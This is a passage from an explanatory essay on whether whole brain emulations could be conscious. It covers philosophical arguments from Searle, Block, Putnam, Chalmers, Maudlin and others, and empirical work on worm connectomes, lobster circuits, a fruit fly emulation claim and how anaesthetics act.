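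Searle objected that a brain simulator copies the formal pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) emphasize in *From Maps to Metabolism* that he allowed that a machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He left it to neuroscience to discover what those powers were. Without that discovery, an opponent can say that the relevant power is the ability to keep the pattern going, which the pipes also have.

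### A nation of neurons

In Block's 1978 example, the people of China run the program together. Citizens stand in for neurons and signal to one another by two-way radio. Satellites display the nation's overall state, and radio links connect the nation to an artificial body that supplies its sensory input and carries out its actions. The nation therefore has inputs, outputs and internal states that cause one another in the right way, but Block found it hard to believe that the nation would have experiences of its own.

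Some functionalists, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, accept that the nation would have a mind. Kanai and Ma are more cautious, saying that many such systems would differ from a brain in ways that might matter, for example because too little happens in them per second. China also has far fewer people than a brain has neurons, so each citizen would have to play dozens of neurons. But Kanai and Ma say that if a strange system did match the brain in every relevant way, its strangeness would not be a reason to deny that it was conscious.

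If the nation is too slow to be conscious, early emulations might be too, since the amount of calculation involved might make them run much more slowly than a brain. A functionalist who thinks that a slow emulation would be conscious, and that the outside world would merely seem fast to it, can't use slowness against Block.

It is also unclear what causes the intuition about China. People usually judge whether something is conscious by its face, voice and movements, which neither a population with radios nor a room full of computers has. The intuition may therefore reflect how little the nation resembles an animal rather than any insight into what consciousness requires. But this doesn't show that the nation would be conscious, and people who find the idea incredible can reasonably ask functionalists for a positive reason to accept it.

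### Does a rock run every program?

These replies all assume that a computer running an emulation has the organization of the brain it models. Searle and Hilary Putnam argued that having a given computational organization means very little, because almost anything can have any such organization. Shagrir recounts Searle's claim that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar. Putnam, who had done much to establish functionalism in the 1960s, went further in 1988 and offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If Putnam was right, and if the right computation is enough for consciousness, then rocks are conscious.

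Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the proof using Putnam's own example, a machine that does nothing but alternate between two states, A and B. Over seven minutes, starting at noon, it goes through the sequence ABABABA. A rock's exact physical condition is always changing slightly, because of radiation and gravity from its surroundings, and Putnam assumes that it never repeats. Call its conditions during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. Now define two states of the rock:

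a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇  and  b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock then goes through the sequence abababa, as the machine requires. A similar definition would match the rock to any other machine that takes no inputs.

Chalmers objects that matching one sequence is not enough. To implement the machine, the rock would have to go into state b whenever it was in state a, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a condition on neither list. An implementation must also follow the machine's rules for states that happen not to come up. Chalmers therefore thinks implementation depends on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances.

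The difference is easier to see in a machine with inputs. Consider a lamp that a single button turns on and off. Its rules are as follows:

| Present state | Next state if nobody presses the button | Next state if somebody presses it |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | On |
| On | On | Off |

Suppose the lamp is off at first, and somebody presses the button in the first, third and fourth minutes but not the second. The lamp's states are then off, on, on, off, on. Putnam's method can match these to five successive conditions of a rock, s₁ to s₅, by defining "off" as s₁ or s₄, and "on" as s₂, s₃ or s₅. But if somebody had also pressed the button in the second minute, the lamp would have gone off. The rock would still have gone into s₃, which counts as "on", so it matches what the lamp did without following the lamp's rules.

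Even this does not quite solve the problem. If the rock gained a scratch for every press, it would end up in a different condition after each possible series of presses. Someone could then label each condition with the correct state of the lamp. Chalmers accepts that this trick works for simple machines, and he finds the result troubling. For example, one device might always output zero, while another works out whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the answer. If the first device also kept a record of its inputs and had a dial with enough settings, it would count as implementing the second.

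Chalmers's solution is to require more structure. In the computations that matter for minds, each state is made up of many smaller ones, just as a brain's state is made up of the states of its neurons. A physical system implements such a computation only if it has a separate part for each of these smaller states and the parts affect one another in the right way. A scratched rock doesn't implement one because it has no such parts.

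Kanai and Ma show what this requirement excludes with a machine that has just two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At each step, x takes the previous value of y. Meanwhile y takes the previous value of x, but flips it if the input u is 1:

x(t+1) = y(t)  and  y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The machine's output is x. If x and y both start at 0 and the machine receives the inputs 1, 0, 0, its outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. A recording of this run would not respond to different inputs. A large enough table could imitate the machine's behaviour by listing the correct output for every possible series of inputs, and nobody could tell the two apart from outside. But if an experimenter changes y in the real machine, x changes at the next step. An ordinary table has nothing corresponding to y that the experimenter could change, so it is only a behavioural imitation.

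An emulation would plausibly meet Chalmers's requirement. The number that represents a neuron's voltage would have its own place in the computer's memory, and changing it would change the numbers for connected neurons at later steps. The influence would pass through a processor instead of along a nerve fibre, but engineers could test for it as they could in the two-part machine. Integrated information theory, by contrast, ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware, not that of the program. Still, Chalmers's account gives a clear reason to say that an emulation has the brain's organization while a rock or a wall does not.

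### Olympia and the replayed brain

Chalmers's reply to Putnam makes consciousness depend partly on things that don't happen, such as how a system would have responded if someone had pressed a button that nobody pressed. In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin had already argued that this was unacceptable.

Suppose a computer has an experience while it runs a certain program on a certain input. Maudlin designed a machine called Olympia that goes through the same series of states in a much simpler way. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. A mechanical arm moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs in the order that this run requires. Olympia does not yet implement the program, because the arm would make the same movements whatever the input.

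Maudlin then connects backup machinery to the troughs. If any trough were in the wrong state, the backup would take over and finish the program correctly. During this run every trough is in the right state, so the backup never starts. But with the backup connected, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so it seems to implement the program.

Computational functionalists therefore seem to have to say that connecting the backup makes Olympia conscious and that jamming it would end the experience, although the same water moves in the same way in both cases. Maudlin thought this was impossible because he assumed that a system's experience over a period depends on its physical activity during that period. Chalmers mentions the argument in a footnote and says that it needs to be discussed in depth elsewhere. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop also rejects Chalmers's reply to Putnam,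 though he doesn't defend Putnam's full conclusion. He and Nasuto argue that if computation were enough for consciousness, rocks, clouds and rivers would have experiences too, and they conclude that computation is not enough.

One answer to Maudlin is that experience depends on what a system would do as well as what it does. Kanai and Ma's answer stays closer to Maudlin's assumption. They require the parts that would respond to other inputs to be the same parts that are producing the system's present activity. In their two-part machine, y affects x at every step and would also make the machine respond differently if the input changed. Olympia's backup does nothing during the run. So Olympia lacks the right organization even with the backup connected, and connecting it does not make Olympia conscious.

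This avoids Maudlin's conclusion, but the same reasoning may also exclude parts of the brain. Kanai and Ma treat Olympia's backup as idle because removing it would leave the present activity unchanged. Many neurons stay silent throughout a particular experience, and removing one might leave the activity of the others almost unchanged too. If silent neurons don't contribute to the experience, then it doesn't depend on everything the person is disposed to do, all of which Chalmers's description of the brain's organization was supposed to include. If they do contribute, Kanai and Ma need to explain how they differ from the backup.

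The neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum raised a related problem for living brains in *Does Brain Activity Cause Consciousness?* (2022). In their thought experiment, technicians record the activity of every neuron in a person's brain during an experience, then use equipment to make each neuron repeat its recorded activity. The neurons fire in the same pattern as before, but the equipment now causes the firing, and signals from other neurons make no difference. The technicians could cut every connection between the neurons without changing the pattern.

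If the person has the experience again, then experience does not require neurons to influence one another, and it is hard to see why they would even have to be in the same skull. If the person does not have the experience, then the firing of all the neurons in a brain does not fully determine what that brain experiences. Neuroscientists who look for correlates of consciousness in recordings of neural activity would then be leaving out an important factor, the cause of that activity.

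Functionalists should say that the experience is absent, because the neurons no longer depend on one another. Someone who thinks that experience comes from the chemistry of active neurons could say that it is still there, since the cells are alive and doing much of what they did before. The case therefore separates the neurons' dependence on one another from their chemical activity, which always go together in normal brains. But nobody can carry out the experiment, and even if somebody did, it is hard to know what the person could tell us, because a replay would only make them repeat whatever they said the first time.

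Emulations make the same comparison much more practical. A computer could save every number that an emulation goes through in one minute and later write the same numbers into the same memory locations in the same order. On a functionalist view, the first run might be conscious, but the playback would not be. The difference can lie in what causes the numbers, rather than in what would have happened with different inputs. The computer calculates each number from earlier ones during the first run but copies each number from a file during the playback. On this view, playing back a recording of an upload's happiest day would not make anyone happy.

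### Maps and mechanisms

The dispute between Putnam and Chalmers returned in 2026 in a new form. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that computation can never produce consciousness because computation exists only for someone who is already conscious. His argument begins with the usual requirement that a system's physical states correspond to those of the computation. If a physical state p causes another state p′, and a program's rules lead from an abstract state A to A′, there must be a mapping f such that

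f(p) = A  and  f(p′) = A′

Lerchner says that physics supplies p and p′ but not f. The voltage in a chip varies continuously, and engineers decide which range of voltages to treat as a 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but if both voltages count as 1, the computation has not changed. The same series of voltages could represent a melody, the melody played backwards, or a list of share prices. Lerchner concludes that a computation needs a "mapmaker", a conscious being who divides the physical states into symbols and gives them meaning. On this view, consciousness has to come before computation, so computation cannot produce it.

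Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner with the example of an electronic gate that has two inputs. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because the output is true when at least one input is. Nothing in the gate determines which function it computes. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that more complex circuits have fewer possible interpretations, but they say that some choice always remains.

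Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that such labels depend on an observer but argue that a system's causal organization does not. The gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, whatever anyone calls the voltages, and the rest of the circuit responds to that output. They compare this to a triangle on a graph, whose angles stay the same if someone swaps the names of the axes. They propose that any computational property relevant to consciousness must stay the same when the labels change, and must show up in how the system responds when someone intervenes on its parts.

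This seems a good answer to Lerchner's examples. If everyone who knew what the numbers in an emulation meant died, the numbers would affect one another exactly as before. Lerchner's melody is also a single series of states, like Putnam's rock, and we can tell little from a single series about how the parts of a system depend on one another.

But Kanai and Ma acknowledge a gap in the answer. The same computer has one causal organization at the level of its voltages, another at the level of its stored bits, and perhaps another at the level of its simulated neurons. All of these could be real, and Kanai and Ma have no rule for choosing the one that matters for consciousness. They say the choice must depend on the system's own dynamics, but leave how to future research. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular emulation is conscious would need such a rule.

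Bishop and Nasuto make two objections to Kanai's version of the view. The first is that saying a brain and a computer have "the same organization" puts them in one class, and a class is an abstraction that somebody has to define. But the same argument would apply to metabolism, which Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on. No two living cells are in exactly the same physical state, so "metabolism" is also a class that somebody has to define. If metabolism can still be a real feature of cells, causal organization can be a real feature of computers.

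Their other objection is that two systems with the same causal organization could still be different physical processes, and that only a system that maintains itself through its own metabolism has anything at stake in what happens to it. This is a claim about what consciousness requires, not about labels or mapmakers, and it would apply even if an emulation's organization were entirely real.

Kanai and Ma reach the opposite conclusion from Lerchner, but theirs is conditional. If consciousness depends on a system's intrinsic causal organization, and an emulation has the same organization as a brain, then the emulation has the same kind of consciousness. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions, and that they have not shown that consciousness depends on organization. Their argument does show that calling something a simulation is not enough to rule out consciousness,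 and that critics need to say what the emulation lacks.

The two sides disagree about whether the organization relevant to a computation belongs to the machine or exists only in someone's interpretation of it. Ma and Kanai have the stronger case on this point, but Lerchner could concede it without accepting that emulations would be conscious. He agrees that the physical changes in a chip are real, and he allows that an artificial system with the right physical constitution might have experiences. He could therefore say that an emulation has a real causal organization, but in the wrong kind of physical process. This would repeat Searle's claim about the storm, and testing it would require knowing which of the brain's physical processes experience depends on.

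## How much of the brain's chemistry would an emulation have to copy?

Even people who think that organization is enough for consciousness, and that an emulation needs no real serotonin, have to know what serotonin does. If a model worked differently from the brain because it left out serotonin's effects, it would not have the brain's organization, and Chalmers's principle would not apply to it. How much chemistry a model must include to work like a brain is an empirical question, and researchers can study it without agreeing about consciousness.

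### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a program could model a brain, adapted from a list that John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the level before it and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing described in the abstract, as in classic AI |
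| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the connections between them |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and the effects of neuromodulators |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules involved in metabolism |
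| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units are, and the internal shape of the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Emulating the brain in more detail takes far more computing power. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second at level 4, 10²² at level 5 and 10²⁵ at level 6. Going from spikes (level 4) to chemical concentrations (level 6) therefore multiplies the computing power needed by ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would first buy that much computing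 power. For level 4, they estimated 2019 with supercomputers and 2042 with ordinary commodity computers. For level 6, they estimated 2044 and 2087.

Models near the top of the list need much less computing, but their programmers need to understand much more. Nobody can program a brain region as a module without knowing what the region does. A model of individual molecules would rely mostly on well-understood mechanics, plus an enormous amount of simple data about where each molecule is. Part of the appeal of emulation is that nobody has to understand the whole brain first, and a model that starts too high on the list loses that advantage.

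In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5, once researchers had learned which details to leave out. Fiala thought a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is particular to one person's brain. He thought it would probably need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals inside cells contribute. These were educated guesses, and researchers still disagree about the right level.

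### Can the small details be summarized?

A model can safely leave out the detail below some level only if its builders can summarize what happens there. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. For example, physicists can accurately predict how a laser's modes grow and decay without tracking the atoms that interact with its electromagnetic field. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow as well.

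A brain might have scale separation in several places. The chemistry inside a synapse may matter only through its effects on signals and on the synapse's strength, in which case a simple rule could replace it. Or a model may need the concentration of each chemical but not the position of each molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if the brain has no scale separation anywhere, whole brain emulation is infeasible, because any model would leave out causes that affect what it is meant to reproduce.

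They admit that scale separation may seem unlikely in something as complex as a brain. They cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. But models at level 4 and below already include individual neurons, so the experiment is mainly a problem for models that average over groups of them.

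The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued in 2025 that brains lack scale separation. They summarize their argument in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). In an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware, so the same program can run on chips with different circuits. Milinkovic and Aru say that a brain cannot be divided this way because ion channels, dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs), circuits and brain-wide activity all affect one another, and that changing the physical details therefore changes the computation.

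They think this is because brains have so little energy to spare. In a talk about the paper, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic argues that keeping the levels independent would take too much energy, so evolution reused the same parts for jobs at several scales. He gives examples of how much happens below the level of spikes. Some neurons never spike but pass on a continuously varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than spikes. Dendrites produce small spikes of their own and can detect the order in which signals arrive. Neurons that are active together also create electric fields, which make other neurons more or less likely to fire even where no synapse connects them.

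These are good reasons to include more detail than level 4, where the simplest models reduce each neuron to a single voltage, but they don't show that no level is detailed enough. Most of the examples involve currents, voltages and channels, which a level 5 model would represent. Scale separation is also possible when different levels affect one another. In a laser, the atoms and the field affect each other, yet the large-scale description still works. To show that brains are more like turbulence, Milinkovic and Aru would need to find small-scale details whose effects no summary could capture.

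Milinkovic and his colleagues estimated how closely large-scale patterns of brain activity depend on finer ones, and found that the dependence is closer during wakefulness than during deep sleep or under some anaesthetics. So scale separation may be a matter of degree, and there may be less of it in a waking brain. But they compared larger patterns of activity with smaller ones, not with the molecules that produce the activity.

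Milinkovic and Aru also emphasize that brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, which a digital computer can only approximate. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) compares this to digital recordings of music. The recording loses something, but the loss doesn't matter if it is smaller than the variation the original equipment produced anyway. Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation requires only that a model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

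This is a good answer in principle, but the standard might be hard to meet. A digital model calculates the brain's state at a series of moments, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that halving the time between these moments typically doubles the computation. They also say that numerical accuracy can greatly affect how a network behaves. An error that always went in the same direction might do more harm than random noise of the same size, because it could build up over time.

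Milinkovic and Aru also suggest that consciousness may require a machine that physically has these features. That requirement would not follow even if every program failed to reproduce what brains do. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they have not fully established why the features should be part of consciousness itself, rather than just part of how living things happen to produce it.

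### What the worm's wiring leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, which makes it a good animal for testing whether wiring is enough. Davy Deng, who is trying to build digital models of small nervous systems at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the failure to emulate the worm from its long-known wiring shows that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. But bad modelling might also explain the failure. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that compared the wiring with the neurons' activity.

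Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, genetically engineered worms so that light could activate their neurons and active neurons glowed more brightly. Other fluorescent colours helped the researchers identify each neuron. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed a laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second, and watched how the others responded. They repeated this with another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

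The researchers combined results from 113 worms to measure 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They counted a pair as functionally connected if activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, whether directly or through neurons in between. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, passed this strict test. Many pairs with a direct synapse between them were not functionally connected.

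Randi and colleagues then built a computer model from the wiring diagram. They estimated the strength of each connection from the anatomy, used gene activity data to infer whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and simulated the same experiment. Pairs of neurons that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than others. But the predictions were poor overall. Their R², a measure of fit, was below 0, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

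One possible explanation was that they had the strengths and signs of the connections wrong. They therefore used whatever values best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections missing from the wiring diagram. The model's fit improved but was still poor.

Another possibility was that neurons were communicating without synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) and some other neuromodulators into the surrounding fluid, where they drift to any cell with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that were bad at releasing these signals. The mutants matched the wiring diagram better than normal worms did. In normal worms, for example, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to, but in the mutants these responses were weak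 or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through these signals, often as fast as neurons with synapses between them.

Even the mutants didn't match the wiring diagram well, so these wireless signals cannot be the whole explanation. Randi and colleagues say that some of the model's other assumptions, such as those about timing, may also have been wrong. The engineered worms were less active than ordinary ones and may have had unusual signalling. Drifting molecules may also work especially well in an animal a millimetre long, because they don't have far to travel.

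Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where such signals could travel. From the results of a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible combinations of neuropeptide and receptor, they kept 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes that interacted strongly enough. They used data on gene activity to identify which neurons make each peptide and which have its receptor. They also had to decide how far a peptide can drift. One peptide comes only from neurons whose fibres lie in a single layer of the worm's main nerve bundle, but neurons in every layer have its receptor. This suggested that peptides can travel between layers, so the researchers rejected the idea that peptides act only on cells touching the ones that release them.

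The peptide network contains 34 percent of all possible connections between neurons under the stricter of the two main assumptions about how far peptides can travel, and 44 percent under the looser one. The synaptic network contains only 2.5 percent. Only about 5 percent of the pairs with a peptide connection also have a synapse. One pair of cell types can signal through 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor. Another type of neuron has no chemical synapses but exchanges peptides with much of the nervous system.

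This is a map of possible signals, and many may be weak or rare, so the peptide network's greater density doesn't mean it matters more than the synapses. Still, the two studies together make it very hard to believe that someone could emulate even a worm from its synapses alone. Humans have about as many genes for peptide receptors as worms do, and most neurons in a mouse's cortex seem to make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them.

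The worm studies don't show that a model has to track individual molecules. Randi and colleagues also used their measurements to predict how the neurons of undisturbed worms would vary together. For each connection, they calculated a curve describing how activity in one neuron affects activity in the other over time. The curves capture the effects of peptides as well as synapses without including any chemistry, and they predicted the worms' activity better than the model based on wiring did. A summary of the chemistry's effects was enough to improve the prediction, as we would expect from scale separation.

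But many of the curves varied between worms, and even between trials with the same worm. Randi and colleagues suspect that neuromodulation and learning were partly responsible. If so, a fixed set of curves would not be enough for an emulation, which would also have to represent whatever changes them. That might require the chemical concentrations of level 6, or perhaps only the simpler treatment of neuromodulators at level 5.

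Modellers have made some progress since then. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and compares the model's responses to stimulation with the 2023 measurements. Other recent models, including the one in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, still leave out signalling beyond the synapses.

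### Different settings, same rhythm

If a model needs channels and chemicals, an influential study of lobsters suggests that some of the numbers describing them can vary a great deal. A small cluster of neurons near a lobster's stomach produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in bursts, always in the same order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit, with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses.

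They used five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, each with a different mixture of ion channels. They also gave every synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect at all to almost complete control of the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

About 4 million of these, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 real lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as how long each burst lasted, and kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range on all of them. This left 452,516 circuits, which had very little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and every synapse but one could have any strength from the weakest to the strongest. Two circuits could produce almost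 the same rhythm even if their synapses and channels differed by a factor of three or more.

If real animals differ this much and still function, an emulation could get many of the numbers somewhat wrong and still work. But nearly 98 percent of the circuits failed the stricter test. It seems the values have to suit one another, so a modeller who chose each one separately from its normal range could easily end up with a circuit that didn't work.

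Prinz and colleagues add that real circuits have to keep working when neuromodulators change their properties, and this requirement might rule out many of the combinations that passed. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. A more recent study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, included a current controlled by neuromodulators and found that the rhythm tolerates changes in synapses better than changes in the neurons' own channels. This is a problem for anyone working from a connectome, which usually shows the synapses but not the channels.

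The lobster study also reveals a problem with checking an emulation. If half a million different circuits can produce a normal rhythm, a researcher cannot identify the circuit from the rhythm alone. Zanichelli and colleagues say that for brain models in general, recording a brain's activity is often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that researchers also need to interfere with particular neurons and see what happens.

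### What current models leave out

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most models of nervous systems largely leave out neuromodulation. Researchers also poorly understand how much it matters to include glial cells, particular proteins, or gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between neurons. Hormones and the way signalling molecules spread through tissue may matter too. Most connectomes lack molecular annotation, the chemical information that electron microscopes mostly miss, so modellers have to guess how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires.

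Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals. Researchers would record the activity of a worm, a young zebrafish or a fruit fly, then map the wiring and molecules of the same individual. They could then build a model of that animal and add or remove details to find out which ones it needs. Very few datasets combine activity and wiring from the same animal, and those that do often lack molecular information.

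There may not be a single point at which a model becomes detailed enough. Linssen and Koene report that a model neuron's errors grow gradually as researchers divide it into fewer compartments, and that there is no rule for how many compartments are adequate. Whether a model is detailed enough depends on what it is for and how rigorously it is tested. Linssen and Koene give the example of the gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. One common variant is associated with slightly better working memory. A model that left out the breakdown of dopamine might seem normal in conversation but have a different working memory from the original person. Many omissions with small effects like this could together change a person considerably.

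### The fruit fly "upload"

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off its antennae, and ate. In its announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, the company said the emulated brain's own circuits were driving several distinct behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the company said its emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

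A few days later the company published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain in the video came mainly from a model Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, based on a connectome of an adult fly. It is a simple level 4 model. Each neuron's voltage rises or falls with its inputs and gradually leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage gets high enough. The model leaves out most of the differences between ion channels. It also has almost no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger, all of which change how a real fly reacts to the same food.

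Eon's team connected this brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's 87-jointed body. When the virtual fly's legs or mouthparts touched sugar, the program activated the model's taste neurons. Virtual dust activated neurons that sense touch on the antennae. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and used it to steer the body, set its speed or start an action such as grooming. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry such commands.

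Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, worked out how to move the legs, so the brain model did not have to. The team compared this to driving a car, where the driver operates the wheel and pedals without controlling each event in the engine. They chose by hand how strongly each command neuron would affect the body. Another published model supplied activity for the visual system, but the team called this activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. They also said the results did not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

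The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the brain model worked like a switch, turning on routines that already existed in the body model. If the brain model sent a badly timed signal, the controllers would still turn it into a normal step, and viewers could not tell. The foundation suggests that even a random number generator connected to such a body could look like a fly. It also points out that the glowing neurons in the video belonged to the visual model, which researchers had trained to perform a task and which does not describe any individual fly's brain.

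The criticism is largely fair, and Eon's own account supports most of it. Calling the brain model a switch may understate what it does, since signals have to pass through the fly's wiring to get from the taste neurons to the neurons that control feeding. Eon reports that the 2024 model had already reproduced much of how flies turn tastes into feeding and touch into grooming, which is good evidence that the connectome contains useful information about these behaviours. But the connectome contributed least to the lifelike movement, which was the most impressive part of the video.

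Other researchers had already made a virtual fly move realistically without copying a brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks, flies and uses its eyes to steer. Its "brain" is an artificial neural network that learned to imitate recordings of real flies, so it imitates behaviour, just as the language model trained on a diary does.

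### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Researchers at the University of Washington responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the 302-neuron worm connectome to a virtual fly's body. The worm has no legs, so its neurons could not have evolved to control any. An artificial neural network translated between the worm's neurons and the fly's body. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reproducing the leg movements of real flies. After training, the virtual fly walked, with the worm model's settings unchanged.

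The researchers concluded that realistic walking is very weak evidence that the brain model is right. They suggested that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning happened in the artificial network. This is plausible, but reviewers for the journal *eLife* noted that the researchers had not tested it. One reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, or shuffle its connections, and see whether the fly could still walk.

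Another reviewer doubted that the model was as meaningless as it looked. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and flies also walk rhythmically, so the artificial network might have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. A worm connectome might help much less with a task such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how the researchers would have known that anything was wrong if they had used a fly's connectome with the correct sensory connections.

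The experiment also did not test Eon's system. Eon's team linked particular neurons to behaviours that biologists had already associated with them, whereas the sphinx's makers trained a network to find any link that worked. Eon had not published a scientific paper for them to reproduce. The sphinx does show that a system can contain a real connectome and produce lifelike behaviour without emulating the animal it resembles. This is true even if the worm's circuits contributed a useful rhythm.

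So matching behaviour does not show that a model has copied a brain's internal dynamics. Behaviour is most misleading when another part of the system has learned it directly, as the fly's walking controllers had. To check the dynamics, researchers would have to look inside the model. They could, for example, activate one simulated neuron at a time and compare the responses with those of a living animal, as Randi and colleagues did with their model of the worm. For a whole brain, this would ideally involve recording every spike in nearly every neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no existing method can do that in any animal.

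## What do drugs and anaesthetics show about chemistry and consciousness?

An injection of propofol, a common general anaesthetic, can end a person's experience in less than a minute, and a tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform it for most of a day. One could argue that because such small amounts of a chemical have such large effects, experience depends on chemistry, and an emulation containing only numbers that represent chemicals could not have any.

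Propofol makes people unconscious, but this doesn't show that consciousness requires brain chemistry. Propofol also stops people from multiplying 7 by 8, and a phone can multiply without any brain chemistry. In a brain, chemical processes drive the activity that does the multiplying, so a drug that disrupts this activity also stops the multiplication. Experience might depend on chemistry only in this indirect way, or it might depend on the chemistry itself. Whether drugs can help decide between these possibilities depends on how they work.

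### From receptor to experience

The anaesthetic propofol acts mainly on GABA-A receptors. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter, binds to these receptors and opens a channel that lets chloride ions into the neuron, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. Propofol binds to another part of the receptor and keeps the channel open longer. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews experiments on the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. In mice, propofol made inhibitory currents in the thalamus larger and longer, so excitatory inputs added up less well and the neurons fired less.

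Propofol reduces communication among the frontal cortex, parietal cortex and thalamus, but leaves networks that do early processing of sights and sounds relatively unaffected. Recordings from inside patients' skulls showed that the patients stopped responding soon after a slow brain rhythm of less than one cycle per second began. Neurons could still fire during parts of each cycle, but activity in different regions was no longer well coordinated.

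Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, which are channels that normally open in response to glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter. In mice, it reduced the total activity of both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, but some excitatory neurons became more active. Kordas describes a study in which people who stopped responding under ketamine later reported vivid experiences, while people who stopped responding under propofol or xenon did not. Someone who does not respond may therefore still be conscious, which makes experiments on anaesthetized animals harder to interpret.

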